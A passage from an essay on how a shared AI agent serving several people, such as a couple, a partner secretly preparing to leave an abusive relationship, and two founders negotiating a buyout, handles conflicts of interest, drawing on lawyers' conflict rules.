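Ana and Ben mostly want the same things from a budget, although Ana wants to save for the move and Ben wants to visit his friends more often. The agent should keep acting for both of them. If it stopped whenever they disagreed, they would lose a useful helper for no benefit.

At the start, the agent should tell Ana and Ben about the no-secrets rule for the budget and explain that it won't argue for either of them. It should also watch for changes in who is taking part. If Ben stops replying, or Ana asks for a list of his purchases but not her own, the agent can ask each of them separately whether the arrangement still suits them. It should stop producing one-sided spending reports, because a budget doesn't need them.

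Ben may tell the agent, "Ana's better with money, just do what she tells you." Cahn and Tuttle would let a lawyer accept such a delegation between spouses on four conditions. Both spouses must understand the powers being delegated and the consequences, and both must know that the lawyer still has to consult each of them. The spouse who delegates must be able to withdraw consent, and the lawyer must revisit the delegation before the other spouse does something that may cause substantial harm. Under the same conditions, the agent can let Ana choose the electricity supplier, but it should check with Ben before she borrows against their flat.

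The agent would have to be sure that it had reached Ben. If Ana knows his passcode, a "yes" from his phone is weak evidence that he sent it. For a large loan, the agent should require him to log in again on his own device and leave the final identity check to the bank.

### A partner who is secretly preparing to leave

Questions about divorce lawyers, a flat for one, a new bank account or how to delete a conversation are warning signs that an agent may need to stop acting for both people. Suppose Clara, who is afraid of Dan, asks their shared agent how much money she would need to live alone. The agent should interrupt before she says more: "I work for both of you, and Dan may be able to read this. Please use a device and an account he can't open." It should mention a domestic abuse helpline and save neither her question nor its reply. If the software has to save them, the agent should have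 told both people that on the first day, because a warning that stays in the history could expose her.

Then the agent has to stop helping the two of them with anything that leaving would affect, such as a two-year lease or a joint loan. Abruptly withdrawing from both, as a lawyer would, could reveal to Dan what had happened. The agent needs a rule, announced earlier, that lets either person pause a major commitment without giving a reason. Even a pause may make Dan suspicious, so once Clara has a safe channel, the agent should ask her whether pausing would put her in danger, because she knows him better than it does. In the meantime, it can keep ordering groceries and leave her location settings alone unless she wants them changed, since a sudden change could also alarm him.

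If Dan asks where his partner is or who she has been talking to, the agent should give the same answer it gives everyone, that it doesn't report on another adult. It shouldn't make up an explanation, such as a dentist's appointment. A convincing lie might protect her better than a refusal, but an agent that decides for itself when to lie to one partner will sometimes misjudge which partner is in danger.

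If Clara isn't afraid and just hasn't decided, the agent can be more direct. It can tell her that it can't keep planning a lease with both of them while she privately plans to leave, and offer to help her tell Dan. Either way, it shouldn't become her adviser against him, because he confided in it for months when it was his agent too.

A lawyer could see Clara alone and then refer her to a colleague at another firm, but current assistants can do neither. A new account with the same company could serve her well if it starts with no access to the shared memory, but she can't check that. The shared agent also shouldn't pass its notes to the new one, because they contain Dan's secrets as well as hers. She should copy her own documents, and any threats he has sent her, before anybody deletes the shared account.

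### Two founders and a buyout

Priya and Lars each own half of a company that makes £500,000 in profit a year, and Lars wants to sell her his half. If they value the company at four times its annual profit, he gets £1 million. At six times, he gets £1.5 million. Both valuations could be defensible, so an agent that recommends one may be moving £500,000 from one founder to the other.

The company's agent should notice the conflict as soon as either founder asks about price, or about what the other would accept. It should send both founders the same message, saying that it works for the company, that it can't advise either of them on the sale, and that each needs a separate adviser. It should then stop valuing shares, drafting offers and answering private questions about the deal. It can still run the payroll and send both founders identical financial records at the same time.

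The agent's role also depends on who buys the shares. If the company buys them, it is bargaining with Lars, and the agent must tell him plainly that it is on the company's side. If Priya buys them with her own money, the company normally isn't a party to the sale, and an agent that helps her has become her personal adviser. Business Law Today raises the same problem for lawyers when shareholders sell their stock. Under the Nebraska Judicial Branch's rule, if the company has to consent before its lawyer can also act for Priya, the consent must come from a suitable official other than her, or from the shareholders. In a two-person company, that in practice means asking Lars, who would be unwise to agree.

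The founders are better placed than Clara, since they can afford lawyers and negotiate openly. But after the sale, Priya will probably control the company's account, including everything Lars asked the agent while he was deciding whether to go. Those conversations may belong to the company, so the agent can't promise to hide them from her. It should have told him that when he first asked what his shares were worth. Anyone with his password could also accept an offer in his name, so the agent shouldn't treat a message from his account as agreement to a price until his own lawyer has confirmed it with him.
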